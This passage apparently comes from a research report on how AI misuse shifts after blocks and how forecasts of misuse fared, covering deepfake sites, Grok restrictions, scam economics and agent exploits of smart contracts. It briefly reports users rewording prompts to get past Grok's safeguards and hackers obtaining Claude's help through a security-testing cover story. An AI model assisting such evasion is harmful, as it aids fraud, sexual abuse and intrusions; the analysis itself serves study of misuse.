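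British criminals have continued to find ways to commit fraud since then. Computer Weekly reports that losses from remote purchase fraud reached £423.5 million in 2025, and that push payment fraud, in which the victim is persuaded to send the money, grew by 19% after the fall in cases that Mishcon de Reya had reported. Which? finds that one-time passcodes deterred card fraudsters only briefly and that remote purchase cases reached a record 3.2 million. Cases grew by 13% but losses by only 3%, so the average theft became smaller. There were fewer victims than cases, because UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts each defrauded card separately, even when one person owns several.

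### Whether people move, and what the move costs them

The card figures combine how many people continue after a block with how much harm each of them can still do. The share of the original harm that remains is roughly the share of people who continue multiplied by the harm each does by the new route, relative to the old one. If 80% of abusers continue but each does only half as much damage, 40% of the harm remains, though a study that counted only how many continued would suggest that the block had mostly failed.

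The second number can also be greater than one. If the same 80% move somewhere they can each do one and a half times as much damage, total harm rises by 20%. Guerette calls displacement benign when it leaves less harm than before and malign when it leaves more.

In the British case, remote fraud grew by about £75 million from 2004 to 2010, while other card fraud fell by about £214 million. Even if all the growth in remote fraud was displaced from other card fraud, it offset only about a third of that fall. These figures leave out fraud on online bank accounts, which reached £52.5 million in 2008, but total fraud would still have fallen if it were included.

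Newcomers can also make it harder to tell how a tool's existing users respond to a ban. The 2019 article criticising DeepNude brought the app so many visitors that its servers failed, and a well-publicised ban could similarly attract new users to the banned tool.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Reddit banned the first deepfake forum in February 2018, and MrDeepfakes launched about a week later. It became one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes. It shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier.

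In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 to measure what happened after the vote and the closure. They studied 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B to avoid sending them visitors. They treated the vote and the closure as one event because the two came so close together.

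The researchers used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the event. For each section devoted to fakes, they found a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar path before the event. The gap between the section's later path and that of the mix was the estimated effect. They then repeated the exercise on each ordinary section, as if it had been the one affected, to see how often a gap that large arises by chance.

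| Section | Weekly posts compared with forecast | Size of the divergence among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Largest of 10 |
| Site A, fakes and AI | +737 | Largest of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | Largest of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Three of the five sections grew significantly faster than forecast. The other two showed no reliable change. Users of site B choose the categories for their own posts, so they may have just relabelled some of them. The 4chan result is the weakest of the three because a section would be the most extreme of ten by chance one time in ten, and an outage had taken the site down for 11 days just before the vote.

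Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity from one site to another. Their data clearly show that posting on these sites did not fall, but are weaker evidence that activity moved. They did not follow individuals, so they cannot say whether the extra posters came from MrDeepfakes. Many probably did not. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and site A alone gained more than five times that many weekly posts. Some former viewers may have started posting, and MrDeepfakes was probably busier in its last year than on average, but these probably don't explain so large a gap.

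Better AI tools are an obvious alternative explanation. Video generators improved quickly during 2025, and any resulting boom would not have reached ordinary pornography sections, so the method would attribute it to the closure. Posting on site A also began to diverge from the forecast in mid-March, weeks before the vote. That might reflect anticipation of the American law, a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content, or simply growth.

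The victims may also have changed. MrDeepfakes was known for fakes of celebrities, and site A's rules allow fakes only of adults with some public profile. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts on 4chan and found that 86% requested sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. If the closure sent people there, it may have moved some of the abuse towards victims less able to defend themselves. The researchers could not test this because they counted posts and contributors, not views or victims.

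### Pressure on payments and hosting

A closed site can reopen elsewhere, so some researchers favour putting pressure on the companies it depends on. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of forums where people make these images, argues for stricter regulation of payment processors, model-hosting sites and file-sharing services, which people use to pass on the models and guides.

Civitai, the model-sharing site that Kamachee and colleagues studied, shows that cutting off revenue can have an effect, but a limited one. The site tightened its content rules in April 2025, and the next month it paused card payments and turned to cryptocurrency. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite this as an example of substitution. Earlier research on other harmful content also found that cutting off revenue deterred people only to a limited extent.

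Still, paying in cryptocurrency takes more effort than paying by card, and some customers will not bother. A site could survive such a switch with far fewer sales, so revenue and the number of paying customers would be better measures of whether the pressure worked than the site's survival.

Payment pressure should work best on the businesses that sell undressing apps, because they lose income when they lose card payments. It should have the least effect on the 4chan boards, where volunteers make images for strangers for free. But the businesses also have the strongest reason to find another way to be paid.

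### Grok after the restrictions

Most of the people who used Grok to sexualise strangers appear only once in Fontana and colleagues' data, and according to the theory, casual offenders like these should stop. The sharp fall in image creation after X's restrictions in January 2026 fits that prediction. But the researchers saw only public conversations on X, so they could not tell whether someone who stopped there had given up or moved to Grok's separate app, which the restrictions did not cover.

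Some of those who stayed seem to have changed their requests. Putting women in bikinis was the best-known use of Grok during the wave, but only 5% of the cases Fontana and colleagues confirmed in February and March involved a change into swimwear, while 28% involved some other costume. They also cite an audit of 43 incidents that found users substituting words to get past the safeguards. Nobody sorted the December and January images into the same categories, so the two periods can't be compared directly.

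### Moves to weaker models

A user blocked by one AI model can often try another. If the substitute is less capable, the block still reduces harm even when every user moves. The bird flu researcher, for instance, got only limited help from Anthropic's weakest models. But a user may also choose a weak model first because it is cheap, so this case is better evidence of how much help users lose by switching than of why this researcher was using a weak model.

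Anthropic says the safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models greatly reduce how much those models can help an attacker. If attackers switched to the company's other models because of the safeguards, they lost some capability but kept enough to break into dozens of organisations.

The effect of blocking someone from a model depends on how much better that model is than the best one they can still use, and on whether the difference matters for their task. Almost any current chatbot can write a romance scammer's messages, so losing access to one hinders the scammer little. Difficult biological research benefits from the strongest models, so losing access to one of those should hinder the user more.

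The protection also weakens as the models still available improve. Once an open-weight model can meaningfully help with dangerous biology, restrictions on other models will do little to stop anyone able to run it.

### The European ban as a test

The European Union's ban on undressing apps took effect on 2 December 2026. The theory predicts that casual users, such as pupils who try an app because they saw it advertised, will mostly stop. Some sellers will probably rename their products or serve Europeans from abroad, and a determined minority will run open-weight models at home. The nine busiest Grok users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so how much harm each group causes matters more than its size.

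To test this, researchers would first need weekly figures for visits to undressing services, app downloads and payments, starting well before the ban. The rise on site A in March 2025 suggests that the baseline should begin months before the legal date. Visit and download records can sometimes be recovered afterwards, but nobody can go back and survey victims.

They would also need a comparison group. Countries outside the EU are the natural choice, though Britain is a poor one because its government has been bringing in its own ban. Location data will be less reliable because users can disguise their country with a VPN, and Site B's administrators already encourage people to use one to avoid British age checks. A fall in recorded European visits could so come partly from Europeans who appear to be somewhere else.

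Usage figures would still leave out images made on home computers, so the most useful evidence would come from the people pictured. A survey could ask the same age groups every year, inside and outside the EU, whether anyone had made a sexual image of them, whether they thought it was AI-generated, and whether they had suffered other forms of sexual harassment. If site visits fell but reports of fakes did not, people had probably moved to other tools. If reports of fakes fell while reports of other harassment rose, some people may have switched from making fakes to harassing in other ways.

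Britain's chip cards looked like a failure in 2008 and a success by 2010, so the comparison should run for several years. The tools will keep improving over that period, so researchers should expect fakes to increase in countries without a ban. If fakes increase more slowly in Europe, the ban could be working even as the total there rises.

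## Models of where misuse goes next

People who lose one tool tend to move to another only if it still seems worthwhile. Knowing in advance which options will seem worthwhile would give some idea of where misuse is heading, whether or not anyone has blocked the old route. A useful prediction would give the area, size or date of the next shift. Researchers have built several kinds of model that can help with one of these, but none that gives all three.

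### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet they come to no harm in a typical year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, explains that criminals who attack millions of people have to make money on average across all their targets. A thief who knows the name of someone's dog may sometimes get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those few accounts are worth. Security engineers often assume instead that an attacker will find the weakest point in a victim's defences, which would leave almost everyone exposed.

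Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition for a profitable attack as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain per attack, including failed attacks, and C is the cost per attack. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, which is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the money and sends it on by a route that banks can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so thieves run short of mules before passwords.

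Sending spam to twice as many people costs almost nothing extra, but a scammer who has to research or talk to each target does twice the work to reach twice as many. That scammer has to choose targets well. Suppose one person in 10,000 would pay up and the scammer needs one success in every 20 attempts. The scammer must find some visible sign that is about 500 times as common among people who would pay as among everyone else. For comparison, by Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even after decades of medical research.

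In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley uses the same reasoning to explain why scammers send emails about West African riches that most people find comical. A more plausible story would bring more replies, but the scammer has to correspond with everyone who replies, and the work is wasted on those who back out before paying. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay. This filtering matters more as victims get rarer. Herley calculates that when victims become ten times as rare, the number a scammer can profitably find may fall a thousandfold.

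### When labour becomes cheap

Chatbots change this calculation because they can exchange messages with targets in place of a person. A hypothetical scam that brings in $2,000 from each victim and costs $20 of labour per target is profitable if more than 1% of targets fall for it. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $0.50 per target, the scam is profitable if more than 0.025% do.

| | $20 per target | $0.50 per target |
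|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed to break even | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Targets that $10,000 will cover | 500 | 20,000 |
| Profit on $10,000 if 1 in 1,000 targets pays | −$9,000 | $30,000 |
| Smallest theft worth attempting if 1 in 100 pays | $2,000 | $50 |

Scams that are cheaper to run also reach wary people and people with only $50 to lose. They reach people whom a scammer would once have needed a translator or an afternoon's research to approach, such as the Kinyarwanda speakers in the task scam that OpenAI described.

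Scammers also have less need to filter their targets. If one person in 10,000 would pay, a scammer who spends $20 per target needs a sign that is about 100 times as common among those people as among others. At $0.50 per target, a sign that is 2.5 times as common is enough. At the lower cost, a scammer can use a plausible story and accept that some people will back out. If this reasoning is right, the opening messages of mass scams should become less absurd as chatbots take over the replies. Researchers could check this in old collections of spam.

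In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026), an independent researcher, expects AI agents to make existing attacks cheaper between 2026 and 2028. Criminals could then profitably attack small and medium-sized firms that once seemed too small to justify a tailored attack. Koch reviewed published evidence and collected no new data.

This reasoning points towards smaller, poorer and less obvious targets and more tailoring, but not to a single next area. Cheaper labour lowers the break-even rate for romance scams, fake job offers, fake shops and blackmail alike. To rank them, a forecaster would need the average gain and success rate for each, and nobody knows these for an untried scam. Both also change as victims learn. If people grew warier of the invented scam and only 1 in 5,000 paid, it would lose money even at $0.50 per target.

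The calculation does suggest where criminals will be short of resources. A gang that can write to 40 times as many people still needs money mules, and it may need real people for video calls, as the dating-app studio did. We should therefore expect criminals to spend more on the stages that AI has not made cheaper, which are good places for banks and police to look.

The formula covers only people who misuse AI for money. Lower costs presumably also encourage a schoolboy to make a fake nude of a classmate, but the formula can't be used to estimate by how much, because his gain can't be measured in dollars.

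### The returns to hacking

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, May 2025) applies this reasoning to hacking. It defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and working out how to use it. Software with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than software with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular products. Because studying each victim would take too long, criminals have also used the same crude method on everyone, usually locking the victim's files and demanding a ransom.

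Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could let attackers find simple flaws in little-used programs and read a victim's files to work out what that person would pay to keep private. They tested the second idea on half a million public emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. Without human help, a language model found that an executive was having an affair with another employee. In a simpler test, a language model found over 600 passwords, with more than 95% of its finds correct, while an ordinary scanning tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct.

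The old tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection and the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, so using a model was profitable only if each extra password was worth more than about $0.40. Carlini and colleagues thought that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely but that falling prices would change this. They also noted that errors matter less to criminals than to most users. If a model reports nonexistent flaws in a tenth of cases, the criminal loses about a tenth of the income.

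They wrote that a language model could set a ransom according to what it found on each victim's computer. Three months later, Anthropic described the criminal who had used Claude to read stolen financial records and estimate what each victim could pay. They also thought that the models then available would give little help to hackers working for governments, which already have plenty of skilled staff. By September 2025, a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state was using Claude for most of the tactical work in its attacks. The models had improved in the meantime, and saving labour proved useful even to a well-staffed organisation.

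The best measurements of cost and return come from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. Someone who finds a flaw in one can often take the money directly, without recruiting people to launder it or demanding a ransom. In a project for Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and ran AI agents against copies of them in a simulator. Between them, ten models robbed 207 of the copies.

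The models might have read about some of these thefts in training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts robbed after the training data ended. The best models succeeded with 19 of these contracts, worth up to $4.6 million. In October 2025, the researchers tried 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two new flaws worth $3,694 in the simulator, and running it cost $3,476.

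These results closely match the invented scam. Each run cost $1.22 on average and each success brought in $1,847, so the agent needed to succeed with about 1 contract in 1,510 to break even, and it succeeded with 1 in 1,425. The total profit was $218, so paying a skilled person for a few hours would have wiped it out. On a real blockchain, other thieves would also have competed for the same flaws. Four days after the agent found one of them, a real thief independently used it to take about $1,000.

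However, the computing needed for a successful theft fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of each run fell as much, the agent would need to succeed in only about one run in 5,000.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, another test of agents on smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) notes that such contracts routinely hold more than $100 billion. Yukseloglu's *EVMbench* (2026) reports that the best models could exploit fewer than 20% of the most serious flaws when the project began, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could exploit over 70%. These percentages are much higher than two in 2,849 because every contract in the test has a serious flaw. A thief's profit also depends on how many contracts are flawed and how much money they hold, and better agents do not change either of these.

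Xiao and colleagues found that the best models' simulated takings doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. But two contracts account for 92% of the value, and the researchers expect the growth to level off eventually. The trend shows that agents went from unprofitable to barely profitable in late 2025 in one unusual market. Profit will probably come later in markets where thieves have a slower way of turning access into money.

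### A time series with one date

Another approach is to look for a change in the records of crime after a new tool appears, and to assume that the next tool will have a similar effect. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tested whether reports of malicious activity rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used interrupted time series analysis, which fits one straight line to the weekly counts before an event and another to the counts after it:

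Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × Timeₜ + β₂ × Interventionₜ + β₃ × Time after interventionₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the number of reports in week t. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the weekly growth before the release. Interventionₜ is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, so β₂ is the size of any sudden jump. β₃ is the change in weekly growth after the release, and εₜ is the difference between the actual number of reports and the fitted line. If the tool had no effect, β₂ and β₃ would be close to zero.

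Luu and Samuel ran this on two collections of reports. Network administrators use AbuseIPDB to report the internet addresses behind spam, break-in attempts and similar nuisances. Its data contained 464,190,074 reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023, presumably with many repeats from week to week. Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency fraud, supplied 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023.

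| | Malicious addresses (AbuseIPDB) | Crypto scams (Chainabuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level per week (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly growth before the release (β₁) | 14,110 | 4.2 |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | 1,120,000 | 722 |
| Change in weekly growth afterwards (β₃) | −16,670 | 10.2 |

Both jumps are statistically significant. Based on the fitted lines, malicious addresses rose by about 24% and crypto scams by about 76%. The changes in growth rate are much less certain. The change is not significant for malicious addresses and only just significant for scams, and the scam result was no longer significant in a second analysis that controlled for the Bitcoin price and for correlation between consecutive weeks.

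Although Luu and Samuel call the later decline in malicious addresses trivial next to the jump, the effect of β₃ accumulates every week. By the end of the data, about 47 weeks after the release, it had shrunk the gap between the two lines from 1.12 million addresses a week to about 330,000.

AI also doesn't explain the shape of the change well. Criminals would have needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do, so its effect should have built up gradually and appeared in β₃. Instead, the data on malicious addresses show a sudden jump followed by a slight fall. Much of that activity is automatic scanning, which doesn't require a chatbot.

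The main difficulty is that β₂ measures everything that changed around 30 November 2022, whatever the cause. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, which could have led to more scams aimed at worried customers, or more reports from them. Controlling for the Bitcoin price would not remove that effect. If a security company had begun sending its logs to AbuseIPDB that month, that would also have produced a jump. Generative AI also did not arrive on a single day, since anyone could download Stable Diffusion from August.

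To separate these causes, researchers need a control series, a count that other events would affect in the same way but that AI should not affect. Suppose reports of some old, fully automatic attack rose by 20% while all reports rose by 24%. At most about four percentage points of the rise would then look like AI's effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used ordinary pornography sections as a control when they studied the closure of MrDeepfakes. Luu and Samuel mention that a control series would strengthen the method, but they did not include one, and they advise caution about causes. Researchers could also run the same equation with invented release dates and see how often it finds a jump as large.

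Even with a good control, a time series can only measure changes in something that people already count. It might measure a shift in crypto scams after the fact, but nobody kept a weekly count of chatbot-altered pictures on X before Grok began altering them.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Risk analysts in industries such as nuclear power break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do the same for hacking. The lead organisation, SaferAI, works on managing risks from AI. For each kind of attack they calculate

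expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, 100 gangs that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of harm a year. If AI raised each of the four numbers by a fifth, the harm would slightly more than double. An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each step. Five steps with a 55% chance each give about 5% overall, and raising each to 65% gives almost 12%, so modest help at many points can greatly increase harm.

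Murray and colleagues built nine attack scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. They used past incidents, news and police reports to estimate the harm without AI, and then asked how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI of a given ability. They measured ability by the hardest task an AI could complete in two tests. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

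No data show how scores on these tests relate to real crime, so the team asked experts to estimate the relationship. It invited 43, and the nine who agreed considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and revised them. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this one scenario, so for the other eight scenarios the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

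Experts broadly agreed on probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, but differed much more on how many attackers there would be and how much damage they would do. In one case an expert gave a value one third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer whatever the AI could do. For the scenario that both human and simulated experts considered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total harm could differ between the groups by more than a factor of ten. A few very high human estimates also pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

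AI at the level of autumn 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The number of ransomware attackers rose more for small companies than for large ones, which fits the argument from costs. AI reduced the expected harm in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top states, partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable tools would hinder skilled hackers. The team suspects that the method caused some of this reduction, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data did.

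A case Anthropic disclosed a month before the study appeared casts doubt on the study's espionage result. The operators in that case did have to check Claude's mistakes, as the simulated experts expected, but they still got most of the work done. Models have improved a great deal since then, so estimates for late 2025 are probably already out of date. The study also estimates the harm from a hypothetical AI that can do every task in both tests. These estimates are higher in most scenarios and have wider ranges.

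Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against treating them as forecasts. They assume that attackers get past every safeguard and leave out any improvement in defences, and both simplifications push the estimates up.

This kind of model can estimate the size of the harm, with a very wide range, but only in areas that someone has already listed. It also fails for new kinds of attack, because if the current number of attackers is zero, no percentage increase will change the total. Murray and colleagues accept that wholly new threats need a different approach. The model still helps show where experts disagree. If one expert puts the harm at $20 million and another at $200 million, comparing their four numbers shows whether they differ about the number of gangs, the success rate or the damage, and therefore what to measure next.

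### How much warning a new capability gives

Predicting when misuse will shift requires an estimate of the lead time, and earlier cases are the obvious source. The table gives rough figures for five of them.

| Misuse | First sign | Appearance at scale | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing private women | DeepNude, June 2019 | Over 100,000 images on Telegram by July 2020 | About a year |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Theft from a British energy firm, March 2019 | Losses of over $5 million in AI "distress" scams in 2025 | Up to six years |
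| Realistic AI videos of child abuse | Dark web, 2024 | 3,440 videos found in 2025 | A year or so |
| Sexualised pictures by Grok | "Spicy" mode, August 2025 | Late December 2025 | Under five months |
| Hacking by agents | Theft from 17 organisations, reported August 2025 | Several groups attacking dozens of organisations by summer 2026 | About a year |

The dates depend on judgement. Counting from the face-swapping forum of 2017 would add almost two years to the first row, and cloned-voice scams may have become common well before the FBI began to count them. The table also includes only kinds of misuse that reached a large scale. The flood of election fakes that officials expected in 2024 never came, so it has no lead time, and an average of the five rows would make it look as if every early sign leads to large-scale misuse.

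In the table, the wait was longest for cloned voices, where early imitations took effort and had to fool someone. It was shortest for Grok, where a company gave a finished tool to people who already had the photographs and the audience. When the first sign of a new misuse appears, a forecaster could therefore ask what is still missing for it to spread. If the only missing step is adding the tool to a popular app, the misuse may spread within a few months.

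The lag between frontier and open-weight models can also help date the misuse that safeguards do hold back, because it shows how long the limits on a new model can last. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months that December. These estimates depend on the choice of tests, and a developer can make the gap look smaller than it is by training its model for a popular test.

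In the smart-contract results, simulated takings doubled every 1.3 months. At that rate, a thief whose model was three months behind the best would take about a fifth as much as one with the best model, and a thief eight months behind would take about a seventieth. Few abilities grow that fast. The lag makes almost no difference for writing scam messages, because older models already do it well enough.

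Three to eight months of warning is enough time to repair important software, alert banks or start a survey, but not to pass most laws or finish most investigations. Ofcom, for example, was still working on the Grok case after nine months. Developers could give more warning by publishing their test findings before they release a new model.

The lag also overstates how much warning there is when safeguards on the frontier model fail. The hackers in Anthropic's reports mostly did not wait for open-weight models, because a cover story about security testing was often enough to get help from Claude. For other people, access may take longer than the lag suggests, because the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has. A gang can rent that power, but a pupil probably won't. The lag therefore gives the earliest date when people stopped by safeguards could have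 a capability, but not whether they will want it or what they will use it for.

### The software flaws of 2026

Counts of software flaws from 2026 give a rough check on all of these models. In November the French technology site Clubic reported, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

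The share of recorded flaws that attackers used held steady, at 1.4% in 2026, but the total grew so much that the number used rose from roughly 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. Both numbers count only detected attacks, and attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in autumn 2026.

Florêncio and Herley's account fits the low share of flaws that are exploited. Besides finding a flaw, an attacker needs enough victims who use the software and a way to make money from them, so most flaws would not be worth using even if finding them cost a tenth as much. But the account does not explain why the share stayed the same. Cheaper attacks should have raised it, and a growing number of obscure flaws of no interest to attackers should have lowered it. The two effects may have cancelled out. Or criminals may already have had as many usable flaws as they needed, in which case the number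 they exploited rose for some other reason.

The number of recorded flaws jumped enormously in 2026, probably mostly because defenders and researchers used AI to look for flaws so that someone could fix them. A time series of recorded flaws could therefore be misread as showing a jump in hacking. The step-by-step models have no input for the number of known flaws. To add one, someone would have to decide whether a new flaw leads to more attempts, a better chance of success or neither, and the experts of 2025 had no data for that decision.

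The lead-time model does worst on this test. By autumn 2025, agents could find new flaws in simulated contracts at a small profit. A forecaster who took that as the first sign might have expected exploitation to surge within a year. The number of exploited flaws about doubled, but only in proportion to the number found.

Carlini and colleagues predicted that criminals would turn to little-used programs. Counting exploited flaws by how many people use the affected software would test this better than the overall share does. If the prediction was right, the share should be rising among programs with a few thousand users, even while it holds steady or falls among popular ones.

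## How past forecasts of misuse turned out

People have published forecasts of AI misuse since at least 2018, and several have now reached their target dates. Forecasters can predict the right area of misuse and still be badly wrong about its scale or timing, so the three need to be judged separately.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to attack others. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described 19 kinds of attack that might become possible within five years, by early 2023.

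*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued, as Koch did eight years later, that cheaper labour would bring more attackers and smaller targets. Its 19 scenarios included chatbots that win people's trust in long conversations and software that estimates how much a victim can pay. Romance scammers now use such chatbots, and in 2025 an extortionist used Claude to estimate what victims could pay. The report also predicted that criminals would imitate voices, and thieves robbed the British energy firm that way 13 months after publication.

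Most of the other forecasts took longer than five years to come true. ChatGPT came out three months before the five years were up, and criminals didn't begin using AI agents to carry out entire computer break-ins until 2025. The forecasts of physical attacks have been the least accurate. In one scenario, a cleaning robot detonates a hidden bomb when it recognises a finance minister's face. The closest case in Anthropic's reports is the drone-swarm software that Russian freelancers tested in simulation, eight years after the forecast.

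The serious omission is sexual imagery. Brundage and colleagues treated fake video mainly as a threat to politics. They did warn that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that people would invent uses nobody had foreseen, but people were already using AI to make sexual imagery when the forecast came out. Reddit closed its deepfakes forum that same month.

University College London tried a more formal method in February 2019, when it invited 31 people from universities, companies, police and government to rank the crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Small groups placed the crimes on a grid with one square at each end and four in the middle column, so they had to decide which few were the worst. They filled in separate grids for how harmful and profitable each crime would be, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop.

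The organisers then added harm to profit, added achievability to difficulty of stopping, and used the lower of the two sums as the crime's final score. A crime with +3 for harm and profit but −2 for the other pair would end up with −2. This keeps harmful but impractical crimes from ranking near the top.

Participants ranked faked audio and video of real people as the greatest concern. They imagined callers posing as an elderly person's child to get money, which is very close to today's "distress" scams. The top group also included tailored phishing, large-scale blackmail and the use of driverless cars as weapons. Criminals have since used AI for phishing and blackmail. Using driverless cars as weapons has not become a common crime, but the 15-year forecast runs until 2034.

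The participants ranked AI-assisted stalking near the bottom because each stalker harms only one person. The list of roughly 20 crimes did not include making sexual images of real people, which would probably have ranked low for the same reason. However, a free app lets thousands of people each harm one person. By July 2020, users of a single Telegram bot had posted more than 100,000 such images.

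In November 2020, the security software company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the EU's police agency, Europol, published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Digital Watch's *New report underlines malicious uses of artificial intelligence*, they expected criminals to use AI to make more money in less time from more victims. Their examples included help with ransomware, ways to fool voice recognition, and malicious software that searches documents for anything valuable.

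These predictions were good guesses. In 2025 the extortionist who used Claude had it search stolen financial records, much as predicted. But the predictions in Digital Watch's summary include no dates or amounts, so it is hard to see what could have proved them wrong.

### Elections and hacking

The warnings about the 2024 elections had a deadline, so they can be checked. People did make political fakes, as officials had predicted, but on a smaller scale. Reviewers found few deceptive ones and no evidence that any had changed a result.

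The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made a series of forecasts about hacking. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, it estimated how much AI would help each type of attacker with each task over the next two years. It expected novices to gain the most, in phishing and similar deception. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with moving around inside a network after a break-in, and novices no help. It also thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

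This matches Google's finding that attackers used Gemini mostly to work faster until January 2025. The estimate for work inside networks looks too low by the end of the two years. Guru and colleagues found that more low- and mid-skilled users sought Claude's help with live operations between September 2025 and March 2026. But seeking help does not prove they got much, so it is uncertain whether the estimate was too low.

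In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC expected AI to increase the number and effect of attacks by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. It called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would have to stay involved. It also warned that technical surprise was likely.

Four months later, a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state had Claude do most of the tactical work in its attacks, but people still approved the main steps. Google reported a fully automated attack in November 2026. Whether that contradicts the agency's forecast depends on whether an attack using flaws that already had patches counts as "advanced", and on whether "to 2027" includes 2027 itself.

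The forecast about existing methods has held up well. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The agency attributed the rise to widely available hacking frameworks, cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

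Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, although companies were finding far more of them. The agency later said that AI-assisted attacks were already rising when Horne spoke, so he may have been forecasting a rise that had already begun.

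### Biology

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

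Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

They were wrong in the opposite direction about how much such abilities would help beginners. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to complete three core laboratory tasks for reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

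| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
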